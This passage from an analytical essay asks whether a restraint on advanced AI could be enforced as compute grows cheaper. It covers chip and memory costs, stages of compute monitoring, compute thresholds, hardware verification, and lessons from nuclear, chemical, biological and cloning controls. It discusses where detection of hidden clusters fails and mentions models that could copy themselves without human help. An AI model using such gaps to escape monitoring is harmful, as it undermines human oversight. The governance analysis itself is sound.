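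A search also has to succeed only once. Each child inherits the results of evolution in a genome of about three billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte. If researchers find a much more efficient way to train AI, they can publish it, or somebody can steal it, and later developers will not have to pay for the search. The objection therefore gives good reason to expect that brain-like efficiency will be hard to discover, but not that it will stay expensive afterwards.

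The brain may not be the most efficient learner possible. Forethought points out that people spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, often from poor material, and that the brain has biological constraints. It cites an estimate that training could become 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ times more efficient than human learning. Even the lower figure would reduce 10²⁴ operations to 10²⁰, which one H100 could perform in 28 hours. These numbers are speculative, and Forethought presents them as a rough note. The brain is much stronger evidence that training could match human efficiency than that it could be ten thousand times more efficient.

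### What it costs to make chips and find methods

Making leading chips requires expensive factories that take years to build. GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026* (2026) puts the cost of a chip factory at $20 billion. Epoch AI estimates that planning and building a new leading-edge factory takes four to five years, and that a major upgrade to an existing one takes about two. Much of the equipment comes from one Dutch company, ASML, which delivers it 12 to 18 months after an order. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's H100s. According to Rock's law, an old rule of thumb, the cost of a new factory doubles about every four years, so fewer companies can afford each generation.

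An expensive factory can still make cheap chips if it makes enough of them. A $20 billion factory adds $2,000 to the cost of each chip if it produces ten million over its lifetime, but only $20 if it produces a billion. Low prices therefore depend on a very large market. A ban on advanced AI could shrink that market, but how much would depend on the continuing demand for chips in phones, games consoles and cars.

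Finding better methods also costs money, because researchers have to test them on large models. Epoch AI expects each tenfold increase in a company's compute to add about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result. Researchers would then have less compute for experiments than if past growth had continued.

Even very fast AI researchers would face physical limits. In *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, O'Shei (2026) argues that people who write code faster still have to wait for cluster time, power and clean data. He discusses a METR evaluation which found that Anthropic's overall progress in capabilities doubled between October 2025 and October 2026, while staff informally reported a twelvefold gain in researchers' productivity. The gap fits his argument, though the staff may have overestimated their own productivity.

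### Demand, and memory prices in 2026

Lower production costs reduce prices only if supply keeps up with demand. Cheaper AI may increase demand for chips so much that total spending on them rises. Epoch AI argues that this depends on how readily buyers substitute AI for other things. From 1945 to 2006 the cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold, yet the share of the economy spent on computers rose to about 1 per cent by 2000. The share then declined, perhaps because most people who wanted computers had them.

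AI could be different because it can replace labour. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American GDP and computing hardware about 0.6 per cent, so if businesses spent as much on computation as they now spend on workers, the hardware share would rise a hundredfold. A hobbyist would then have to outbid employers for chips. Suppose, for illustration, that one H100 could run an AI worker worth $50,000 a year. As long as chips were scarce, nobody would rent out an H100 for much less. Thirty years of H100 time, the amount in the brain calculation, would cost $1.5 million instead of $200,000.

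Memory chip prices have already risen steeply. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* forecast in February 2026 that contract prices for ordinary DRAM, the working memory in most computers, would rise by 90 to 95 per cent in a single quarter. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369 per cent higher than a year earlier, although makers shipped only about 4 per cent more memory. The price of one common type of chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Prices per gigabit, once 20 to 30 cents, reached about $2.

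Higher DRAM prices also affect people who copy a model instead of training one. A leading open model has about a terabyte of weights. Enough DRAM to hold them cost roughly $2,000 at the old prices and costs $16,000 at $2 per gigabit.

The fivefold rise in memory prices reflected scarcity rather than an equal rise in manufacturing costs. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* forecasts that the three largest makers will generate about $300 billion in free cash flow from DRAM in 2026, about 65 per cent more than in the whole previous decade. The high-bandwidth memory used beside AI processors costs about three times as much to manufacture as ordinary DRAM, but ordinary DRAM was selling for nearly the same price. Because a new factory takes years to build, prices can stay well above costs for years.

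How long the memory shortage will last is uncertain. *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) reports a TrendForce forecast that prices will stabilise in 2027 and drop in 2028. *Adata boss predicts memory shortages and soaring DRAM prices will persist* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Adata's chairman thinks the shortage could last another decade. Adata sells memory, so its chairman has an interest in buyers believing this.

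Processors have been scarce too. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that half the providers surveyed had sold out of H100s and the similar H200s. Customers had already booked all the new rental capacity due to open before August or September.

A shortage delays cheap AI, but better methods soon make up for it. If everything a developer bought rose in price as much as that DRAM chip, about 5.5-fold, the increase would cancel more than five years of ordinary improvement in chips, but only a year and a half of improvement in methods at threefold a year. Hardware prices can also fall below cost. If AI companies bought too many chips and went bankrupt, their creditors would sell the hardware for whatever they could get, and private buyers could afford much more of it.

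### Which limits depend on politics

Landauer's limit applies whatever governments do, but it is too remote to keep AI expensive. The ceiling on conventional chips is closer and could matter within a few decades, though it would still leave computation perhaps hundreds or thousands of times cheaper than it is now. The most important limit for restraint would be the smallest number of operations that can produce a dangerous system. Judging by the human brain, the operations needed to produce a system that learns as well as a person could be well within a small company's budget.

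Chipmaking is concentrated partly because few companies can pay for the factories or acquire the skill to run them. It is also a result of policy, because governments decide whether to let ASML export its machines, whether to subsidise competitors and whether to allow mergers. The small number of suppliers would make a restraint much easier to enforce, but only while governments kept that number small.

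High prices work against established companies by attracting new competitors. *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in Q2 2026* (Choi, 2026) reports a sharp rise by CXMT, a Chinese memory maker. According to ICTbusiness, Samsung and Micron are expanding their capacity in response to competition from companies like CXMT. CXMT's success shows that a few established companies cannot count on keeping a profitable market to themselves. It is not strong evidence that TSMC or ASML will soon have a rival, because leading processors and the machines that print them are harder to make than memory.

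Governments could also make chips expensive on purpose, by taxing them or licensing fewer factories. The effect on private buyers would be much like that of the 2026 shortage, but could last longer because it would not depend on demand. But the countries that make chips would have to give up some of the income and military strength that chips bring, and any one of them could abandon the policy.

None of these limits gives a date by which AI must become cheap. Researchers might find a training method as efficient as the brain within a few years, or they might still be looking in a century. If they found one, stopping the production of new chips would come too late, because so many already exist. TSMC made between one and two million H100s in 2024 alone, and a million of them at full speed could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 17 minutes.

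## What enforcement would have to monitor as costs fall

To stop someone from building a forbidden AI system, inspectors have to monitor something the builder needs. Today that is a very large number of advanced chips. As the cost of a given capability falls, builders need fewer chips and eventually only an ordinary computer, so inspectors have to watch more people and look more closely at what they do.

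The table divides this process into five stages. The data-centre counts come from estimates made in 2023, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses to work out where detection fails.

| What inspectors must cover | Whom they watch | How many | Main methods | How intrusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres (10,000 or more H100 chips) | A few companies and governments | 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds draw enough power | Satellite images, electricity records, resident inspectors | Low for the public, but companies may expose trade secrets |
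| All clusters above a small size | Smaller firms, universities, hospitals | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres could hold 100 H100s, and many smaller clusters exist | Chip registries, location checks, surprise inspections | Moderate |
| Ordinary computers | Anyone with a good graphics card | Many millions | Controls built into every machine, searches of homes | Very high |
| The running of existing models | Anyone who uses a capable model | Potentially every AI user | Cloud companies' records, checks on models, monitoring of queries | High, because queries can be private |
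| Research and knowledge | People able to improve AI methods | Thousands or tens of thousands | Interviews, whistleblowers, limits on publication | High for a small group, and it restricts speech |

Governments might not reach these stages in order. They would have to monitor the running of models as soon as someone trained a dangerous one, even if training still cost billions. They would also have to restrict research early, because continued research makes it necessary to inspect ordinary computers.

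### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They think monitoring and tracking would remain workable as the compute threshold fell, because inspectors can check each known chip individually and only a handful of companies can make new ones. Finding hidden chips would become infeasible much sooner.

A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. In one test, a satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, though the sample had only four of the smaller ones. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity.

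Suppose a dangerous system now takes 100,000 H100s to train. If the training time stays the same and only methods improve, the necessary cluster shrinks as follows:

| H100s needed | What inspectors would look for | Years at threefold progress | Years at sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | A building with unusual cooling | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | A building cooled like a hospital | 4.2 | 2.6 |
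| 100 | A container | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| 1 | A single computer | 10.5 | 6.4 |

Satellites would be reliable for only a year or two. More efficient chips would shorten that period, since a building with the same power supply could do more computation.

Sales records can help track chips that satellites cannot. Researchers using public sources have traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. A million is at least ten times as many as Barnett says a frontier model needs, though the untraced chips probably have many owners. Intelligence agencies may be able to find more of them. But Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

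If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, the stock of hidden chips would gradually shrink as they wore out. But better methods would make each surviving chip more useful, so tracking chips would not work for long without a limit on research.

### When ordinary computers are enough

Enforcement may have to monitor ordinary computers before any single one can train a dangerous system, because many could be used together. Kryś and colleagues report that newer training methods can reduce communication between groups of chips by as much as 500-fold, so the chips no longer need to be in one building. Volunteers for Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, pooled about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak. AI training is a different kind of work, and spreading it out does not reduce the total compute required. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect large companies to keep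 their lead, but a restraint has to hold against people far behind them as well.

Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for the data traffic of a scattered training run. Watching internet traffic would affect people who have nothing to do with AI, and he doubts it would catch a competent adversary.

Mistakes also become a bigger problem as monitoring covers more machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, in tests where nobody was trying to fool it. If 5 per cent of checks were wrong, inspectors would have about 50 errors to sort out when checking 1,000 data centres and about 500,000 when checking ten million home computers.

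### Watching models that already exist

Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, the smallest cluster that enforcement would have to monitor drops immediately from at least 10,000 processors to a few. This is a larger drop than six years of threefold annual progress in methods would cause.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the main existing compute thresholds and finds that they apply only to training, not to running a model. A developer can make up for a smaller training run by letting the model reason for longer or try a problem many times. In Ansari's example, this reduces the training needed for a capability from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴.

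Ansari assesses twenty ways to monitor or control the running of models, and finds that commercial providers already use the technology behind fifteen of them. For instance, cloud companies can verify customers' identities and keep records. But these measures depend on the provider's cooperation, and Ansari rates none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. They also do little to constrain someone who runs published weights at home. When a provider cooperates, monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does.

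### Watching research

A research ban would involve far fewer people. Scher and colleagues propose that governments interview the researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Barnett adds that a secret project would struggle to recruit leading researchers without anyone noticing, because there are so few. But states may refuse to let inspectors into classified laboratories, and researchers may move to countries that don't cooperate. More people would also need monitoring as knowledge spread, and interviews would be of little use if AI systems did the research.

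### Barnett's closing window

In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett asks whether governments that later wanted to restrain AI would still be able to. He describes fifteen ways they could lose that ability, in four groups, and rates how hard each would be to undo:

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware governance failures | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
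| Erosion of training thresholds | Algorithmic progress; new paradigms and longer reasoning | Training spread across many sites; failure of research restrictions | None |
| Dangerous models | Creating one; releasing one; releasing one that can run and copy itself without human help | None | None |
| Political obstacles | None | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

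The five developments in the "almost impossible" column all concern knowledge or software, which people can copy at almost no cost. Governments could in principle still collect scattered chips, and a state that refuses inspections could later accept them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

These developments also make one another worse. If governments lose track of existing chips, for example, each improvement in methods becomes more dangerous because it can be used on hardware that nobody is monitoring.

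Barnett puts the creation of a dangerous model in the "almost impossible" column because its developer could not prove to rival states that every copy was gone. Even a complete, tamper-proof log of the training run would not prove this, because someone might have extracted the weights from the chips without leaving a trace in the log. This would be easier for the developer than for an outsider. Governments would then have to monitor the developer's use of AI and keep watching for stolen copies, but someone could have moved a copy elsewhere before the monitoring began.

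He also doubts that governments will recognise a point of no return as they approach it. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until it is trained. He therefore advises governments to act before the evidence is clear, by tracking chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated, paying for research on monitoring, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and beginning talks between the United States and China. He also suggests that small buyers rent computing power from cloud companies instead of buying chips, so that the hardware stays in a few places.

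Barnett works at MIRI, which favours a halt, and the ratings are his own judgements. The case for acting early is persuasive for chip tracking, which would cost little now and be hard to introduce later. It is less clear that governments could still control only training. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help someone build a harmful successor, and he assumes that no existing model qualifies. But within weeks Amodei warned that AI systems had begun to speed up AI research. If some of today's models already meet the definition, governments would have to monitor from the start how people run them.

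### How fixed thresholds age

A fixed compute threshold captures more models over time. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10²⁵ operations in training, and two had used more than 10²⁶. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected the growth of total AI compute and assumed that developers would keep dividing it among large and small models as they had from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 models above 10²⁵ (90 per cent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (45 to 148).

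The forecast could be too low because it relies on a database that includes only notable models. It could also be too high, at least for 10²⁶ FLOP, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less compute than that. As methods improve, a fixed threshold can burden regulators with many ordinary models while missing capable ones that used less compute.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that rises with the largest training run. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest, it would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This would keep the regulators' workload steady, but only because they would stop controlling older levels of capability as the frontier advanced. That suits a law about the most advanced systems. A lasting limit at a fixed level of capability needs a threshold that falls as methods improve, which would cover more and more developers.

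Even the starting point is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed international agreements whose outright bans begin at thresholds between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. This thousandfold difference equals about six years of progress at a threefold annual rate.

Counting training operations also misses some of what makes a model capable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pretraining compute as an example of a measure that has become less reliable, because reinforcement learning and the compute used to run a model now matter more. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that if pretraining stops driving progress, regulators will have to follow more companies using more varied methods. He wrote when pretraining seemed to be stalling. OpenAI's 2026 figures show it has since sped up, but his argument still applies if other methods have also become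 important.

### What regulators have done

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer. The European Commission can change this threshold without new legislation, but no formula adjusts it automatically. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Anthropic lowered its recommended threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. Raising the threshold reduces the number of companies to supervise, but regulators have to lower it to keep covering the same capability as training costs fall.

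*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, however, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

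On 2 August the Commission gained the power to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the law covered all 165 models in the 2028 forecast, each member of staff would have four or five to examine. The law will not cover some of them, because their developers do not offer them in Europe.

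A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari's study of hardware finds that the American, European and British approaches all rely on companies' own compute figures and have no independent technical way to check them. International monitoring has barely begun. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway, with the signatures of 20 more countries, have proposed creating a global organisation to keep watch on AI safety. The EU backs the idea, despite American resistance to international regulation.

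### Whether monitoring must mean mass surveillance

Monitoring becomes mass surveillance when it covers people who are not suspected of anything and reveals what they are doing. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would do both. A less intrusive system would reveal only whether someone had complied with a particular rule.

In 2020, Andrew Trask and colleagues described "structured transparency", a framework for such systems. The system should answer an agreed question without exposing the underlying data or letting anyone work backwards from the answer to the data. The inspector needs assurance that the data are genuine and the calculation is correct, and no single party should be able to change the question. For AI, the question might be whether a training run used fewer than 10²⁴ operations, and the inspector would learn only "yes" or "no".

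Chip location checks tell an inspector roughly where a chip is, but not what it is computing. A trusted computer sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and returns it. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Several such computers can narrow down the location. Barnett wants chips to stop working unless they pass these checks.

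Workload attestation checks what computation a chip has performed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a small processor, attached to an AI chip, that keeps detailed records of the chip's work, called receipts. The processor combines the receipts into a summary, such as the total number of operations in a training run, and sends only the summary to the inspector. If the processor cannot do this automatically, the inspector's representative could examine the receipts in a controlled room and take away only what they remember.

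In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose combining such devices with network taps, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. They think states could eventually verify each other's compliance without exposing models, data or code. They consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller ones. They also warn that verification could itself concentrate power, so it matters who controls the monitors.

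Much of this technology is not ready. Ansari cites an estimate that reliable meters on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. The cost of the hypothetical $100 million training run would probably fall to $10,000 in four to seven years. If governments waited for fully private verification, individuals could be able to afford the system before the controls were in place.

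Proofs of compliance should be enough for large data centres once the technology works, and perhaps for small clusters whose chips inspectors have tracked since manufacture. They stop being enough when ordinary computers can train a dangerous system, because only machines with the right hardware can supply proofs, and existing home computers don't have it. Governments could require that hardware in every new computer, and the proofs would reveal very little about honest users. But governments would still have to find older machines and altered ones, and that search would cover people who had done nothing wrong.

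Similar methods could show which model a cloud company is running. Full mathematical proofs can take hundreds of seconds per query, so *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking a few randomly chosen steps of the calculation instead. This would help enforce a rule that allows only approved models, but it could not show whether a question about a virus came from a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. To judge that, a person or a program has to read the question and perhaps find out who asked it.

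Compliance with a research ban is even harder to prove privately. A chip can record how many operations it performed, but no device can verify that a researcher has not thought of a better training method or shared one.

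## What happened to earlier restraints when the technology became cheaper

Enriching uranium, growing anthrax, cloning animals and editing genes all became easier after governments restricted them. Nobody can inspect what a scientist knows about enriching uranium or growing anthrax. One government began violating its agreement within about two years of signing it, while other restraints have lasted for decades. How cheap the technology became explains only part of that difference.

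### Uranium enrichment and the spread of the bomb

An atomic bomb needs plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent of it and weapons usually require about 90 per cent, so the hard part is separating two nearly identical kinds of atom. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a comparison by R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear scientist. The American wartime plant at Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could do the job with gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope drifts to the wall. A plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. In 2014 it might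 have cost as little as $20 million.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, concludes that nearly all states could build basic centrifuges without foreign help or controlled materials, and that inspectors would find a secret plant extremely hard to detect. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says his study covered 21 centrifuge programmes and drew on interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He thinks the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he found 14 countries had acquired centrifuges using skills and staffing that many or most developing countries could now match.

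Around 1960, American officials began to worry that gas centrifuges could help more countries build nuclear weapons. One of their contractors, Union Carbide, reported that a small secret centrifuge plant would not be too difficult to build, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). Some countries copied the technology instead of inventing it themselves. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces its spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took designs from the Dutch company where he worked and later sold them.

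Yet nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Only Pakistan and North Korea have acquired them since about 1980, when Kemp thinks the barrier was disappearing. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the weapons by the 1970s.

Kemp gives several reasons why most states capable of building nuclear weapons have not done so. Many seem content to know that they could build a bomb if they needed one. Many also depend on trade and security ties with the United States and other opponents of proliferation, and would lose more than they gained by building one. He thinks norms matter too, since nearly all countries have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The countries hardest to restrain are those that are isolated or fear for their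 existence. He found only one or two countries, Libya and possibly Iraq, whose own politics and bureaucracy seem to have held them back.

This is good evidence that ability can spread much faster than the wish to use it. But a $20 million plant is cheap only for a state. There are about 200 states, each with a government that others can threaten, reassure or cut off from trade. Centrifuges never put the bomb within reach of millions of private individuals, who would have been much harder to bargain with.

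Nuclear restraint could tolerate some exceptions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted five nuclear powers from the start, and four other countries now have nuclear weapons outside it. Other states could live with each newcomer because they could still deter it. Scher and colleagues believe that a single builder of superintelligence could cause a catastrophe. If so, even one exception would mean that restraint on superintelligence had failed.

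States have also used force against nuclear programs. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants. Diplomatic efforts to strengthen the treaty have achieved little in the past decade. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the 2026 conference ended in deadlock over Iran. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also deadlocked, each over a single regional issue. The treaty remains in force when a conference fails.

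### Whether a taboo prevents nuclear war

The states that have nuclear weapons have also refrained from using them in war since 1945. In the 1950s several American officials expected the weapons to be used, partly because their cost was falling. General James Gavin wrote in 1958 that nuclear weapons "will become conventional for several reasons, among them cost". Admiral Arthur Radford, the country's most senior military officer, predicted that the world would accept their use as soon as people could get hold of them.

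Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, quotes both men and argues that they were wrong because of a nuclear taboo. She defines this as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first, which still allows states to own them and prepare to use them. The taboo is the belief that first use is wrong, not merely the fact that nobody has done it.

She considers the rival explanation that non-use simply served the interests of the nuclear powers. The American government opposed any ban on use for years because it wanted to be free to rely on its arsenal, while protest movements, the United Nations and countries without the bomb pushed for one. The stalemate between the superpowers became a factor only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had appeared. She also thinks the taboo restrained the United States in cases where no one could have retaliated.

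Other researchers have tested whether ordinary Americans share the taboo. In 2013 the political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked respondents to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on a fictional al-Qaeda laboratory that was developing a nuclear bomb, and varied how likely the conventional strike was to destroy it. When both strikes were equally likely to work, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike was half as likely to work, about half preferred the nuclear one.

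Sagan and Valentino then tried to recreate the choice President Truman faced in 1945. In July 2015 they gave a representative sample of Americans a made-up news story in which Iran attacks an American warship and Congress declares war. The president can send troops to march on Tehran or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. According to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017), about 60 per cent would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers.

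If a restraint depends on public disapproval, a leader may be able to break it with public support, because people can approve of a decision without preferring it. War on the Rocks reports that respondents in the same survey saw the strike that killed 2 million as worse than the ground war, but were willing to trade 100,000 Iranian lives for those of the 20,000 soldiers. At least 59 per cent would have backed the president's decision to attack even if they had preferred something else.

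*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a larger version of the experiment, with 2,957 American adults. The researchers varied how many soldiers the ground war would kill and whether the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians or 2 million. Support for the smaller nuclear strike rose from 13.8 per cent when they mentioned no military deaths to 50 per cent when the ground war would kill 40,000 soldiers, and support for the larger strike rose from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent. Even when the ground war would kill only 100 soldiers, more than a fifth of respondents preferred to use the bomb.

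Support also depended on which options people were given. Among people who had first seen only the strike that killed 2 million, 27.6 per cent supported it. When the researchers added the smaller strike, support for using one bomb or the other rose to 40 per cent. One respondent called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain".

Someone with a true taboo would not weigh the act, so the number of soldiers saved should make no difference to them. The steady rise shows that many Americans do weigh it. But half of the respondents still rejected the smaller strike when it would have saved 40,000 soldiers, and about 70 per cent of all choices in the study were for the ground war. A minority probably holds something like a taboo, and many others probably have a strong aversion that can be overcome if the strike would save enough soldiers.

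Schwartz (2024), in *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth*, reaches a similar conclusion from surveys in the United States and India. Between 37 and 54 per cent of respondents supported nuclear strikes even when a foreign country carried them out. He thinks some people hold a weaker norm against nuclear use, since many still opposed strikes in scenarios that emphasised the benefits. He also notes that none of the imaginary targets could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

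Gelpi and Assaf (2020) criticise such experiments for using fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. Respondents also know that nobody will die because of their answer, whereas a president would have to give the order, and advisers could not promise that the bomb would end the war. So the surveys are strong evidence that the public would not stop a determined leader, but they don't show what leaders would do. Tannenwald's evidence is better on that point, because it includes what officials argued in private.

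A 2025 experiment by Sagan and Valentino suggests a different source of restraint. They showed people arguments for and against nuclear use together, as in a real debate. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that moral and legal arguments had little effect. Support for nuclear use fell when people were warned that an American strike might encourage others to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies, and it stayed lower after they heard the counterarguments.

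That is a calculation of self-interest, and it works because whoever breaks the norm expects to live with the consequences. But an AI developer would have little reason to care about the precedent it set if it believed that superintelligence would give it a permanent lead over everyone else.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons, but it did not set up any inspections. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and within about two years was setting up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people on a secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which the government blamed on contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the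 Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's role only in 1992.

For those twenty years the convention looked much more successful than it was. The Soviet Union broke the rule because it feared that the other superpower was doing the same and because nobody had the right to inspect. Its programme did not depend on biology becoming cheap.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, and its members have destroyed every stockpile they declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The United States finished last, in 2023. Armies lost little by giving these weapons up, because masks and suits protect trained soldiers, the wind may carry the gas the wrong way, and explosives usually work better.

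Chemical weapons are more useful against people without masks. Iraq used them to kill thousands of Kurdish civilians at Halabja in 1988. In August 2013 the Syrian government fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin into suburbs of Damascus, killing at least several hundred people. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention a few weeks later, under threat of American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its air force used sarin again in 2017.

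Kemp considers the chemical norm a model for the nuclear one. Iraq and Syria don't fit well with his claim, made to MIT News in 2014, that the few dictators who built chemical weapons were "universally shunned" and that their regimes collapsed. Many governments kept dealing with Iraq while it was gassing Iranian troops in the 1980s. Bashar al-Assad ruled Syria for more than eleven years after the Damascus attack, and the rebels who overthrew him in December 2024 were fighting a civil war that had begun before the attack. Years of disapproval had not persuaded him to give up his chemical weapons, but he agreed to do so within weeks when threatened with air strikes.

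Private groups have been limited mainly by their own incompetence. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult that recruited trained scientists, tried biological weapons first. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of its building in Tokyo, but it had grown a harmless strain used in vaccines. It then made sarin, and in March 1995 its members released the liquid on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and sending thousands to hospital. A purer batch and a better way of spreading it could have killed far more.

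Aum Shinrikyo is a real example of premise 3, the claim that when many actors are able to proceed, some will want to. No norm held it back, but even with money, chemists and years to work undisturbed, it produced a weapon far less deadly than it wanted.

Companies charged roughly $10 for each base, or letter, of a synthetic gene around 2000, and less than 10 cents by the late 2010s. At those prices, the cost of the poliovirus's 7,500 bases, which American scientists first built from scratch in 2002, would have fallen from about $75,000 to under $750. A Canadian team later rebuilt horsepox, a much larger relative of smallpox, for about $100,000. Nobody is known to have attacked anyone with a synthetic virus. That may be because a norm restrains biologists, because assembling and growing a virus still takes skill, or because few people with the skill want to. The record is not enough to distinguish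 these explanations. AI that can coach a beginner through laboratory work would weaken only the skill barrier.

### Human cloning

In 1996 Scottish scientists cloned a sheep, Dolly, by moving the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg with its own nucleus removed. It took 277 attempts to produce one lamb. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of human babies, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning. The United States has never passed a federal ban.

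Cloning has improved a great deal. Companies clone pet dogs for about $50,000. In 2013 American researchers made cloned human embryos to extract stem cells, and in 2018 a Chinese team announced two cloned monkeys after implanting 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. A well-equipped fertility clinic could probably attempt a human clone, yet no one has confirmed the birth of one. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious group that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl in December 2002 but never offered proof.

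The ban on human cloning seems to have held worldwide for almost thirty years with hardly any policing, and people who believe in taboos could cite it as their best case. But few people want a clone. Couples who cannot conceive have other treatments, including donated eggs and sperm, and a cloned child gives its parents no advantage over other parents. The founders of Mechanize explain the absence of clones this way, and nothing in the history contradicts them. Someone who wanted a clone would also have to find egg donors, surrogate mothers and doctors willing to risk many miscarriages and perhaps a badly disabled child.

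Cloning shows that a restraint can survive falling costs when the technology offers little benefit, but it is weak evidence about technologies that offer a large benefit.

### Editing human embryos

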